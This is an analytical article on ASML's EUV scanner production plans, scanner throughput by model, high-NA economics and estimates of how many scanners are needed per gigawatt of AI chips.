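ASML sets its capacity target by comparing its customers' forecasts with estimates of what its factories and suppliers can produce. Dassen described the target of 85 machines for 2027 as the current balance between the two, according to Benzinga. When an analyst asked whether 85 was the upper limit, he said ASML would look for ways to make more if customers needed considerably more.

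Adding up chipmakers' forecasts can overstate demand for ASML's machines. TSMC, Samsung and Intel may each plan capacity for the same AI chip order, which only one of them will win. In a shortage, chipmakers also have a reason to ask for more machines than they need, in the hope of getting enough. They can change their forecasts without penalty, so ASML needs some evidence of how firmly they intend to buy.

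Orders are a better sign of demand. By July 2026 ASML had almost enough orders to fill its low-NA capacity for 2027 and a substantial number for 2028. Dassen said it was rare to have orders so far ahead. Chipmakers' long-term agreements with their own customers also backed these orders more firmly than a forecast of phone sales would.

However, a large order book has been a poor guide to ASML's shipments before. The company entered 2023 with orders worth about €40 billion, nearly twice its 2022 sales, but its EUV shipments still fell that year. Customers that no longer need a scanner soon usually ask to delay delivery, and ASML has little to gain from refusing, because it will depend on these companies for decades.

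Down payments make orders firmer. ASML takes payments in advance on many of its machines, which gives it cash to buy parts and gives the customer a reason not to cancel. To see how much difference this can make, suppose that the capacity for one more scanner a year costs ASML €30 million a year if it stands idle, and that selling the scanner brings in a gross profit of €130 million. The €30 million is an assumption, meant to cover space, equipment and staff. Adding the capacity is worthwhile if the chance of selling the scanner is higher than:

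break-even chance = idle cost / (idle cost + profit from the sale) = 30 / (30 + 130) = 19 percent

On these numbers, ASML should expand even if it thinks the extra scanner will probably not sell. If a customer that cancels also forfeits a €30 million deposit, about an eighth of the price, ASML loses nothing from the cancellation and can expand for any customer willing to sign. A deposit protects ASML much less against a postponement, because the customer keeps its claim to the machine while the cabin stands empty.

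The result changes if a missed sale is only a delayed one. A chipmaker that can't get an EUV scanner in 2027 may wait until 2028. ASML then loses only a year's return on the €130 million, or about €10 million at 8 percent. The break-even chance rises to 30 / (30 + 10) = 75 percent, so ASML should expand only if it is fairly sure of the demand. Its real position is between the two cases, because some customers will wait but others will change their plans, and a boom may end before ASML has served everyone in the queue.

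### Does ASML plan for too little AI demand?

Patel argued in March 2026 that the whole supply chain was planning for too little demand. He said AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic know how many chips they need, Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and each supplier further down plans for fewer still. ASML and Zeiss considered an increase from 60 scanners a year to 100 a large expansion, but Patel thought the industry needed a couple of hundred.

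Small amounts of caution can add up along the supply chain. An AI company's demand passes through at least five steps to reach the maker of mirror glass: Nvidia, TSMC, ASML, Zeiss and Zeiss's own supplier. If each plans for 10 percent less than its customer asks for, the last one prepares for only 59 percent of the original demand (0.9⁵). The most cautious supplier can then hold back all the others.

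The events of 2026 support much of this. ASML raised its targets in July and was looking for still more capacity by October, when it admitted that its plans for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand. If its forecasts had been unbiased, it should have lowered some of them. The slump had also cost ASML less than one might expect from its caution. Its gross margin stayed above 50 percent from 2023 to 2025, even though it sold far fewer scanners than planned.

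Dassen answered a similar question in July, when an analyst asked whether ASML was waiting for orders before adding capacity. "We're not waiting, we're preempting," he said, noting that ASML was preparing for 110 scanners in 2028 without orders for that many. That was true, but the preparation was still an investigation, which costs little. ASML had nearly all its 2027 orders when it announced the 30 percent increase, so that part of the plan involved much less risk. Large orders by ASML for 2028 optics and other parts with long lead times, placed before customers had bought the scanners, would be better evidence for Dassen's claim.

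Whether ASML could have met Patel's target of a couple of hundred scanners a year also depends on the date. At a cycle time of 15.5 weeks, making 200 a year would require 60 cabins, more than twice the 27.5 estimated for 2026. Zeiss would have to more than double its reported capacity, and its current expansion took over four years from breaking ground to opening the first building. To make 200 scanners in 2028, the companies would have had to start in about 2024, just after ASML's previous forecast had failed. Few boards would have approved that, and SemiAnalysis itself had thought the smaller plan of 2022 too ambitious. The criticism is fairer for 2025, when AI orders were growing and ASML could have started on new buildings a year earlier than it did.

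A scanner boom could also end as suddenly as the last one. With about 90 deliveries in 2027, the installed base would reach around 470 by the end of that year. If chipmakers then wanted 25 percent more capacity, they would need almost 120 new scanners in 2028, slightly more than ASML is considering. If they wanted only 10 percent more, they would need 47, and more than half of ASML's expanded production capacity would stand idle. ASML could survive that, but it could ruin a small supplier that makes one part for one customer.

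Patel mostly blames companies for not believing in AI. It is probably at least as important that extra capacity mostly benefits companies other than those paying for it. He estimates that about $1.2 billion worth of scanners can support the chips for a $50 billion data centre. A shortage therefore costs AI companies and chipmakers far more than it costs ASML, which may only make the same sale later, perhaps at a better price. Patel says ASML has never raised prices by more than its machines improved, but Dassen told analysts in July that strong demand was giving the company more freedom on pricing.

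The customers could change this by paying for some of the capacity. Patel describes how Nvidia secured much of TSMC's output by committing to non-cancellable orders earlier than Google and Amazon did. In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to buy 23 percent of the company for about €3.9 billion and to contribute another €1.4 billion to its research, largely to speed up EUV. A similar agreement for factories and mirror-making equipment would let ASML and its suppliers build for 2029 and 2030 without bearing the whole loss if the demand didn't appear.

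## Faster machines: the growth that unit counts miss

ASML plans to deliver 30 percent more low-NA scanners in 2027 than in 2026, but it expects them to add about 45 percent more wafer capacity, because the newer models are faster. The main low-NA scanner ASML sells in 2026 can complete up to 230 EUV passes an hour. The model it introduced in 2019 could complete 135, probably at the same dose.

### Speeds by model

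The table's launch ratings for the first two models come from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* and *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*. The NXE:3600D rating comes from van Gerven, and the NXE:3800E rating comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. The NXE:3800F figure comes from MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

| Model | First delivered | Wafers per hour at launch | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Best later figure |
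|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | 125 | 20 | 145 |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | 170, or 135 at the higher dose | 20 and 30 | |
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 160 | 30 | 185 |
| NXE:3800E | 2024 | 195 | 30 | 230 |
| NXE:3800F | 2027 (planned) | 260 | probably 30 | |

At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, the newer NXE:3600D is 19 percent faster than the NXE:3400C, which fits the 15 to 20 percent improvement given in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. It looks slower only because ASML changed the dose at which it quotes speeds.

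Each model has also become faster after its launch. The first NXE:3400B shipped in early 2017, rated at 125 wafers per hour, according to CDRinfo's *ASML 3400B Production Platform For EUVL Ready For Shipping* (2017). A year later, ASML ran one at 140 in its own laboratory, according to CDRinfo's *SPIE* (2018), and *Inside EUV*, an Optics.org article, put the model's top speed at 145 in 2019. ASML (2023) demonstrated 185 on the NXE:3600D. An upgrade took the NXE:3800E from 195 to 220, and ASML raised it to 230 in April 2026. All three models gained 16 to 18 percent, although a speed shown in ASML's laboratory may take a while to reach customers.

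ASML's growth is much faster when these gains are counted. In 2021 it delivered 16 low-NA scanners from the NXE:3400 family, which could each expose 135 wafers an hour, and 26 NXE:3600Ds, which could each expose 160. Together, these 42 machines could expose 6,320 wafers an hour. The 65 planned for 2026 can expose about 14,000. The number of machines delivered annually rises by 55 percent over the five years, or 9 percent a year, while their combined capacity rises by 122 percent, or 17 percent a year.

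### What sets the speed

A scanner's time on each wafer divides into exposure and everything else, mainly moving the wafer between exposures and swapping it for the next one. In seconds:

exposure time = dose × exposed area / power reaching the wafer

wafers per hour = 3,600 / (exposure time + time for movement and exchange)

ASML's rating for the NXE:3400B assumes 96 exposures per wafer, each 26 by 33 millimetres. Together they cover 824 square centimetres, more than the wafer's 707, because the outer exposures extend past its edge. A dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre therefore takes 24.7 joules of EUV light per wafer.

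The NXE:3400C's throughput ratings at two doses can be used to separate exposure time from movement time, assuming 96 exposures per wafer and the same movement time at both doses. The scanner spends 21.2 seconds on each wafer at 170 wafers per hour and 26.7 seconds at 135. The extra 5.5 seconds deliver another 8.2 joules, so about 1.5 watts reach the wafer, or 0.6 percent of the 250 watts that sources produced at the time. Mirrors that each reflected 70 percent of the light would together pass about 2 percent, so a real scanner loses more light than those reflection losses alone would explain.

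| NXE:3400C | At 20 mJ/cm² | At 30 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure time per wafer (seconds) | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| Movement and exchange (seconds) | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Wafers per hour | 170 | 135 |
| Wafers per hour with twice the power | 229 | 195 |
| Wafers per hour with unlimited power | 353 | 353 |

Doubling the power halves the exposure time but leaves the other 10.2 seconds per wafer unchanged, so output rises by 35 percent at the lower dose and 45 percent at the higher one. Those 10.2 seconds limit this scanner to 353 wafers per hour, however powerful the source.

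The real gain from doubling the power would be smaller still unless the stages also sped up. At 20 millijoules, each exposure on the NXE:3400C takes about 0.11 seconds, during which the wafer travels 33 millimetres and the mask four times as far. Halving that time means moving the wafer at almost 60 centimetres a second and the mask at 2.3 metres a second. After each exposure, the wafer stage has to brake, step sideways and reverse, and it takes longer to stop from a higher speed.

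ASML has therefore had to improve the mechanics as well as the light source. At 220 wafers per hour, an NXE:3800E spends 16.4 seconds on each wafer. If movement and exchange still took 10.2 seconds, it would have only 6.2 seconds to expose the wafer and would need 2.7 times the light power of the NXE:3400C. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* attributes much of the gain to a new lower module with faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler, and the rest to a stronger source.

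ASML's target of 330 wafers per hour with a 1,000-watt source leaves 10.9 seconds for each wafer. With the mechanics of 2019, only 0.7 seconds of that would remain for exposure, so the scanner would need more than 20 times as much light. A 1,000-watt source gives four times as much as the 250-watt source of that period. Most of the remaining gain must come from moving and exchanging wafers faster and from losing less light on the way to the wafer. Fouquet gave 2031 as the date for 330 wafers per hour. That may be a little early, because the roadmap that Tom's Hardware reproduces puts a 300-wafer model in 2030 or 2031 and the 330-wafer model in 2032 or 2033.

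### How 30 percent more machines become 45 percent more capacity

When Dassen gave the 45 percent figure in July 2026, he said the models would change as well as the number of machines, according to Benzinga. ASML is delivering NXE:3600Ds and NXE:3800Es in 2026 and will deliver NXE:3800Es and NXE:3800Fs in 2027.

ASML has not published the split between the two models for 2027. The next table shows a 2027 mix that would produce Dassen's figure if 13 of the 65 scanners in 2026 are NXE:3600Ds.

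| Model | Wafers per hour | Scanners in 2026 | Capacity in 2026 | Scanners in 2027 | Capacity in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 13 | 2,080 | 0 | 0 |
| NXE:3800E | 230 | 52 | 11,960 | 57 | 13,110 |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 7,280 |
| Total | | 65 | 14,040 | 85 | 20,390 |

Capacity rises by 45 percent because there are 31 percent more machines and the average machine is 11 percent faster (1.31 × 1.11 = 1.45). Dropping the NXE:3600D raises capacity more than introducing the NXE:3800F does. If all 85 scanners in 2027 were NXE:3800Es, capacity would still rise by 39 percent.

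A third of the year's machines is a lot for a new model, and Fouquet said in April that the NXE:3800F would help with capacity around 2028. Dassen may have counted the 2026 machines at the older rating of 220 wafers per hour. In that case, 85 NXE:3800Es at 230 would give a 45 percent increase on their own, and every NXE:3800F would add to it. So the figure is plausible whether ASML ships many of the new machines or hardly any. According to Evertiq, ASML was looking in October for additional capacity for 2027. If it finds some, the figure could prove too low.

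The 45 percent compares one year's deliveries with the previous year's. It does not mean that the world will be able to expose 45 percent more wafers in 2027, because most of the scanners in use that year will have been in place already. To estimate the growth of the whole installed base, suppose that all the low-NA scanners delivered since 2017 are still running and that half of those delivered in 2024 and 2025 were NXE:3800Es. The low-NA base at the end of 2026 then looks like this:

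| Model | Scanners | Wafers per hour each | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B and C | 102 | 135 | 13,770 |
| NXE:3600D | 175 | 160 | 28,000 |
| NXE:3800E | 95 | 230 | 21,850 |
| Total | 372 | 171 on average | 63,620 |

Adding 20,390 wafers per hour to this base increases its capacity by 32 percent, while the number of scanners grows by only 23 percent. The capacity increase depends little on the assumed split for 2024 and 2025, since it would be 31 percent if all those machines were NXE:3800Es and 34 percent if none were. Faster models therefore add about nine percentage points to capacity growth in 2027, but the total is still well short of 45 percent.

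### Upgrades to machines already in use

Dassen said upgrades would come on top of the 45 percent. He told investors in April that upgrades are a very fast way for chipmakers to add capacity, and by July customers were taking almost any improvement available. According to ASML, many upgrades are now mostly software, so a fab gets the extra speed at once and loses little production during installation. These upgrades also need no new mirrors from Zeiss and no cabin in Veldhoven.

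ASML expects its revenue from service and upgrades to grow by more than 30 percent in 2026, from €8.2 billion in 2025. In the second quarter, this revenue was almost €300 million higher than ASML had forecast, mostly because of upgrades. But it is a poor measure of added EUV capacity, because it includes maintenance and also covers DUV machines.

The demonstrated speeds give a better idea of what upgrades could contribute. If all 175 NXE:3600Ds went from 160 to 185 wafers per hour, they would add 4,375 wafers per hour, or 7 percent of the installed base's capacity. That is as much as 19 new NXE:3800Es would add. Upgrading them all in 2027 would raise that year's capacity growth from 32 to 39 percent. Some of these machines have probably been upgraded already, which would make the remaining gain smaller.

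Raising the 95 NXE:3800Es from 220 to 230 wafers per hour adds only as much capacity as four new machines. Each upgrade adds its gain once, whereas ASML ships new scanners every year. Software can't give an older machine the stages and wafer handler of a newer one, so an NXE:3600D is unlikely to reach 230 without expensive new hardware.

### Why fabs get less than the rated speed

A rating describes a scanner that exposes wafers at a fixed dose without interruption. A fab gets fewer:

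actual wafers per hour = speed at the fab's dose × share of time the scanner is available × share of that time it spends on wafers

Finer patterns generally need a higher dose of light because EUV photons arrive at random. A dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre delivers about 20 photons per square nanometre. A square 13 nanometres wide receives around 3,400 on average, and that count typically varies by its square root, about 59 photons or 1.7 percent. A square 8 nanometres wide receives 1,300, with a variation of 2.8 percent. The resist absorbs only some of the photons, which makes the percentage variation larger, and a spot that gets too few can leave a broken line or a missing hole. Reducing the smaller square's variation to 1.7 percent would take 2.6 times the dose.

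ASML rates its high-NA scanners at 50 millijoules, which suggests that it expects the finest layers to need much more than 30. At 50, the NXE:3400C would expose 96 wafers per hour. The effect on an NXE:3800E depends on how much of its time it spends on exposure and how much on movement. If it spends half on each at 30 millijoules, its speed would fall from 230 wafers per hour to about 172 at 50.

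In 2019, EUV scanners were available about 75 percent of the time on average, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. Customers who postponed ASML's frequent updates reached about 85 percent. Raising availability from 75 to 90 percent gives a fab 20 percent more wafers from the same machines. Across 300 scanners, that would be equivalent to adding 60 machines, close to ASML's entire low-NA output for 2026.

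Small lots can reduce a scanner's output because it may have to change masks and settings between lots. Fabs usually move wafers in lots of 25, which an NXE:3800E exposes in six and a half minutes. If each change took one minute, the scanner would lose 13 percent of its time with lots of 25 and 43 percent with lots of five. A fab making one AI processor in huge numbers can avoid most of this loss, unlike a fab developing a new process or making small quantities of many designs.

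A scanner loses output when wafers reach it unevenly. Between exposures, wafers go through many machines that coat, etch, clean and inspect them. If an etching machine breaks down, the scanner runs out of wafers. When the etcher restarts, a queue builds up in front of the scanner, which can't go faster to make up for the lost time. Fabs can reduce this idle time by keeping more unfinished wafers waiting, but every wafer then takes longer to complete.

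These losses multiply, so an NXE:3800E that runs at 172 wafers per hour, is available 90 percent of the time and processes wafers for 85 percent of that time averages about 132 an hour, or 57 percent of its rating. Under the same conditions, an NXE:3400C averages 73, close to the 75 that Patel uses in his estimates of AI chip supply. The 90 and 85 percent figures are assumptions, since chipmakers rarely publish such numbers.

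One of the few disclosed production figures dates from before EUV entered volume production. Photonics Media's *EUV Exposure Tool* (2016) reported that an NXE:3350B at a customer's site was exposing more than 1,200 wafers a day, or more than 50 an hour averaged over 24 hours. Its best day was 1,488 wafers, or 62 an hour. Five customers' machines had been available more than 80 percent of the time over four weeks. The numbers came from ASML, which had reason to choose good examples while it was persuading chipmakers to adopt EUV.

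### High-NA scanners

A high-NA scanner can increase output by replacing several exposures with one. It prints features 1.7 times smaller than a low-NA machine does, which allows 2.9 times as many transistors in the same area from a single exposure, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*. Fouquet said that customers had reported going from three EUV masks to one for some layers, and from about 100 process steps to 10. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* attributes the same reduction, from three exposures to one, to Intel.

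The first model, the EXE:5000, handles 110 wafers per hour. Tom's Hardware puts its successor, the EXE:5200B, at 175 for ordinary layers and 135 when each chip needs stitching. Stitching is necessary because high-NA optics print only about 430 square millimetres at once, half the area of earlier EUV optics. The biggest AI processors cover around 800, so the scanner has to print each one as two halves that meet precisely. Malik attributes the 175 figure to the 1,000-watt source, but that source was still a demonstration.

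The benefit of a high-NA machine depends on how many low-NA passes it replaces. The table compares an EXE:5200B with an NXE:3800E that exposes 230 wafers per hour.

| Low-NA passes replaced | Layers an NXE:3800E finishes per hour | EXE:5200B's output relative to that, without stitching | With stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 0.8 times | 0.6 times |
| 2 | 115 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 77 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |

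The EXE:5200B costs about $380 million, 1.4 times as much as a low-NA scanner at about $270 million. On scanner cost alone, it is clearly better value when it replaces three passes, slightly better when it replaces two without stitching, and worse when it replaces two with stitching. This comparison somewhat understates high-NA's value, because its rating assumes a higher dose and a single exposure also saves masks, etching and coating. Lower availability, however, reduces that value. IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026) gives 84 percent availability for high-NA machines in September 2026, with 90 percent expected by the end of the year and 93 percent later.

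High-NA scanners have so far contributed little to the world's output. Malik gives a total of 500,000 wafers exposed by December 2025, and IT之家 gives more than 1.35 million by the start of September 2026, an increase of about 100,000 a month. Spread over the ten machines then running, that is 14 wafers an hour each, around a tenth of the rated speed. Some of the ten started partway through the period, and most were used to develop processes rather than to make chips for sale, so this rate is a poor guide to what the machines can do in production.

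Deliveries are also slow. ASML says it recognised the sale of one high-NA scanner in the third quarter of 2025, and it recognised two in the fourth, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. It recognised one in the second quarter of 2026. If all ten high-NA machines in use in September worked at full speed on layers that otherwise took two or three passes, they would replace 15 to 23 low-NA scanners, about 4 to 6 percent of the installed base.

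### Intel's first products and TSMC's objection

ASML (2026) announced in July that Intel was using high-NA scanners to make some of its Core Ultra Series 3 laptop processors on its 18A process. These chips are already on sale, so the machines are no longer printing only test wafers. The announcement is weaker evidence that high-NA saves money, because it covers only part of one product line and Intel does not expect to depend on high-NA for its most critical layers until its next process, 14A. Trial production on 14A is due to begin in 2027.

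TSMC considers high-NA machines too expensive and has ruled them out for its A16 and A14 processes, the two generations after 2 nm. It will use multi-patterning on low-NA scanners instead. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, has said the company will adopt high-NA machines when they bring a measurable benefit. When an analyst raised TSMC's objection on the July call, he suggested that customers might manage even three low-NA exposures at a competitive cost.

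Fouquet answered that ASML designs each new generation to lower the cost of patterning, but that the saving appears only once the machine is mature. He recalled similar doubts about low-NA scanners in 2018 and 2019 and called Intel's announcement perhaps the strongest sign so far that high-NA was approaching maturity. He still conceded TSMC's main point for now, since he described high-NA as not yet mature enough to be cheaper.

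The comparison with 2018 also leaves out ASML's continuing improvements to its low-NA machines, which compete with high-NA. An NXE:3800F at 260 wafers per hour would finish 130 two-pass layers an hour. An EXE:5200B without stitching would finish only 1.35 times as many, slightly less than its price premium over today's low-NA model. Higher low-NA prices would favor high-NA. If an NXE:3800E cost $325 million and the high-NA price stayed the same, the EXE:5200B with stitching would break even on two-pass layers. Dassen said long lead times would delay the effect of any price increase.

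To avoid stitching, ASML is working with chipmakers on 12-inch masks that would let a high-NA scanner print the largest AI processors in one exposure, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026). ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, said this would make the machines 40 percent more productive. The figure is believable, because the EXE:5200B is already 30 percent faster without stitching, and larger exposures would also mean fewer stops and turns per wafer. But mask makers and chipmakers would have to change equipment built around today's six-inch masks. ASML expects a pilot line in 2031 and volume production by 2033, a year or more after its low-NA scanners are due to reach 330 wafers per hour.

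## How many scanners a gigawatt of AI chips needs

Patel estimated in March 2026 that making the AI chips for a one-gigawatt data centre takes about three and a half EUV scanners working for a year. The number may be closer to two with the newest scanners. Most of the uncertainty is about how many wafers a scanner exposes per hour in a busy fab, which chipmakers rarely disclose.

### From wafers to scanners

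The number of scanners needed for a given output of wafers is:

scanners = wafers per year × EUV passes per wafer / (wafers per hour × 8,760 × share of time running)

A year has 8,760 hours. The wafers-per-hour figure must be the rate a fab achieves while its scanner is running, which is lower than ASML's rating because of higher doses, mask changes and waiting.

Suppose a large logic fab starts 100,000 wafers a month and exposes 20 EUV layers on each, with one pass per layer. The fab needs 100,000 × 12 × 20 = 24 million passes a year. Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers per hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it completes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 591,300 passes a year. The fab would need 41 scanners, almost as many as the 44 low-NA machines ASML sold in 2025.

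An NXE:3800E that averaged 132 passes an hour around the clock, as estimated earlier for a fab using a higher dose, would complete about 1.16 million passes a year, so the same fab would need 21 scanners. It would need 14 if each scanner ran 90 percent of the time at its rated speed of 220 wafers per hour.

### Patel's calculation for Rubin

Patel based his estimate on Rubin, the generation of AI processors that Nvidia planned to release in late 2026. He gave the number of wafers of each kind, a figure of 20 passes per 3 nm wafer, and a total of about 2 million passes. The other figures in the table are based on an assumed 14 passes per 5 nm wafer, a commonly quoted number, with the remaining passes assigned to memory.

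| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | about 14 | 84,000 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 4.8 | 816,000 |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2,000,000 |

Dividing 2 million by 591,300 gives 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounds to three and a half. Memory accounts for almost three quarters of the wafers but about 40 percent of the passes, because a DRAM wafer has far fewer EUV layers.

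The same 3.4 scanners can make another gigawatt of chips each year. The estimate therefore links the number of scanners in fabs to the gigawatts of new chips made per year, and doesn't directly measure how many gigawatts are already running.

### Are 55,000 logic wafers enough, or too many?

SemiAnalysis, Patel's company, published figures in the same month that can be used to check his estimate. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculated that if TSMC gave a quarter of its 3 nm smartphone wafers to AI, those wafers, about 109,000, would make around 0.7 million more Rubin processors, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers make 352,000 processors, and a gigawatt shared among them gives each about 2.8 kilowatts. That is plausible for a chip that draws roughly two kilowatts itself and also needs memory, networking and cooling. The two estimates agree, but they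 may share the same mistakes because they come from the same company.

The size of the chips suggests a lower number of wafers. Each Rubin processor contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, and a wafer has room for about 60 of them. A standard formula estimates how many will work:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a die area of eight square centimetres, 45 percent of dies would be free of defects. Designers include spare circuits, so many dies with a defect can still be sold. If 60 percent of dies were usable, the 704,000 needed for a gigawatt would take about 20,000 wafers.

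Some of the other 35,000 wafers go into the chips around the processors. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC also uses its 3 nm process for Nvidia's Vera CPU, for the switches that connect the processors, and for chips in the optical links. Even if these chips together took as much silicon as the processors, the total would be about 39,000 wafers. The yield would then have to be as low as 43 percent for the total to reach 55,000. So Patel's number is probably somewhat high, unless yields on these chips are poor. With 39,000 wafers, a gigawatt would need 2.8 scanners.

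Both numbers are small compared with TSMC's output. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates chip supply, divides TSMC's revenue from each process by a typical wafer price, $20,000 for 3 nm. The result is about 1.28 million 3 nm wafers in 2025, enough for 23 gigawatts at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis' estimate for the year, which Epoch AI uses as a check, is about 7 percent lower.

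The figure of 20 passes per wafer is less doubtful. Patel says a 3 nm wafer has around 70 patterned layers, 20 of which use EUV. TSMC's first 3 nm process used considerably more EUV layers, but Chiam and colleagues say that the later version, which most customers adopted, has far fewer. Later generations may need more. An increase from 20 to 25 passes would raise the requirement to 3.8 scanners per gigawatt.

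### The memory wafers

Much of the memory in an AI system is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues. Buyers accept this because HBM is faster. Patel calculates that one stack of the HBM in Rubin transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same length of the processor's edge would transfer at most 128 gigabytes a second.

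The 170,000 memory wafers stand up well to a check. A Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and every two processors share a Vera CPU with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. For 352,000 processors:

- HBM: 352,000 × 288 = 101 million gigabytes, which takes as much wafer area as about 405 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM
- Ordinary DRAM: 176,000 × 1,536 = 270 million gigabytes

Together they take up as much wafer area as about 676 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Spread over 170,000 wafers, that is almost 4,000 gigabytes per wafer, or about 2,000 16-gigabit chips. Each chip would cover about 35 square millimetres, which is about the size of a modern DRAM chip. Memory made on older processes would need more wafers.

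The number of EUV passes per memory wafer is much less certain. It differs between manufacturers and rises with each generation, as memory makers replace multi-patterning with single EUV exposures. A gigawatt would need 2.3 scanners if the average were one pass instead of 4.8, and 4.3 scanners if it were eight.

Memory per processor is also growing. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, the next version, to have about four times as much HBM per processor. Each processor will contain four large dies instead of two, so it will probably use more power, and fewer will fit into a gigawatt. If each draws twice as much power, HBM per gigawatt will double. That would add about 100,000 memory wafers and raise the requirement to 4.2 scanners.

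### How fast scanners really work

At 220 wafers per hour and 90 percent running time, a scanner completes 1.73 million passes a year, and a gigawatt needs only 1.2 scanners. Patel's speed is about a third of that. The difference has to come from the dose, the age of the machines and lost time. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, a research note that repeats his calculation, partly attributes the low speed to the several EUV exposures each wafer needs, but Patel already counts those when he multiplies by 20 passes.

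World wafer production gives a rough idea of how much work scanners actually do. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 add up to about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers and 2.4 million 5 nm wafers worldwide. At 20 and 14 EUV passes per wafer respectively, these needed about 62 million passes. An average of about 289 scanners were in place that year, so these wafers required only about 25 passes an hour from each scanner, averaged over every hour of the year.

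Memory, 2 nm chips, older processes and research also used passes. To bring the average up to Patel's 67.5 passes an hour (75 an hour, running 90 percent of the time), they would have needed 1.75 times as many passes as all 3 nm and 5 nm production. The average scanner in 2025 may have made fewer passes an hour than Patel assumes, and it certainly made far fewer than its rating. But some scanners were still being installed, and others were in fabs without enough orders. The average shows how much work chipmakers gave their machines, which may be well below what the machines could do in full production.

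An older comment on a SemiAnalysis page also suggests low speeds. It claims that ten EUV scanners could support only about 15,000 3 nm wafers a month, which at 20 passes per wafer is 41 passes an hour for each machine. The comment promotes a competing kind of light source, so its writer had a reason to make existing scanners look slow. Scanners have also improved since then.

Patel said he was ignoring improvements in scanner speed to keep the calculation simple. His figure of 75 wafers per hour suits a machine like the NXE:3400C at a high dose. The mix of low-NA scanners expected at the end of 2026 has an average rating of 171 wafers per hour. Assuming a busy fab gets 55 percent of the rated speed, a better guess for that mix is about 94 passes an hour around the clock, which gives 2.4 scanners per gigawatt.

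### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps Patel's numbers for the rest. The yields are based on the assumption that 60 percent of the dies on his 55,000 wafers are usable. The power per processor includes its share of the power used by everything else in the data centre.

| Assumption | EUV passes per gigawatt (millions) | Scanners per gigawatt |
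|---|---|---|
| Patel's numbers | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 nm yield of 80 percent | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 nm yield of 45 percent | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| One EUV pass per memory wafer | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Eight EUV passes per memory wafer | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 3.5 kilowatts per processor | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2.1 kilowatts per processor | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Scanners running 75 percent of the time | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Average speed of the end-2026 scanners | 2.0 | 2.4 |
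| NXE:3800E in a busy fab | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 220 wafers per hour, 90 percent running time | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Changing the yield, memory or power changes the number of scanners needed per gigawatt by about a third at most, but replacing the scanner speed Patel uses with that of an NXE:3800E halves the number.

If Nvidia designs a processor that draws 25 percent more power from the same amount of silicon, each gigawatt needs a fifth fewer wafers and scanners. Chipmakers can then fill more gigawatts of data centres without making more silicon. A more efficient processor raises the number of scanners needed per gigawatt, but each gigawatt then does more computing. Estimating how much AI the scanners can support therefore also requires knowing how much computing each wafer provides.

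Other companies' chips can need about as many wafers per gigawatt as Rubin. The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply about 13.7 of Google's TPU v7 processors per 3 nm wafer, twice the number of Rubin processors. If each TPU, including its share of the data centre's other power use, draws a little under half as much power as a Rubin processor, a gigawatt of TPUs also needs about 55,000 wafers.

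### From 700 scanners to 200 gigawatts

Patel used his ratio to estimate how many AI chips the world could make in 2030. He started with the 250 to 300 scanners already in fabs and added 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and more each year after that, up to 100 in 2030. This gives about 700 scanners by the end of the decade. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could make chips for 200 gigawatts a year if all of them were used only for AI chips.

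ASML's plans have grown since then. This estimate starts with the 372 low-NA scanners expected by the end of 2026, then adds 85 in 2027 and 110 in each of the next three years. It assumes that chipmakers retire none of them. The total reaches 677 at the end of 2029 and 787 at the end of 2030. Scanners that arrive during 2030 work for only part of the year, so the estimate uses the average of these two totals, 732.

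| Estimate for 2030 | Scanners at work | Passes per scanner (millions a year) | Scanners per gigawatt | Ceiling (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026 | 700 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 200 |
| ASML's later plans, Patel's speed | 732 | 0.59 | 3.4 | 216 |
| ASML's later plans, faster models | 732 | 1.02 | 2.0 | 375 |

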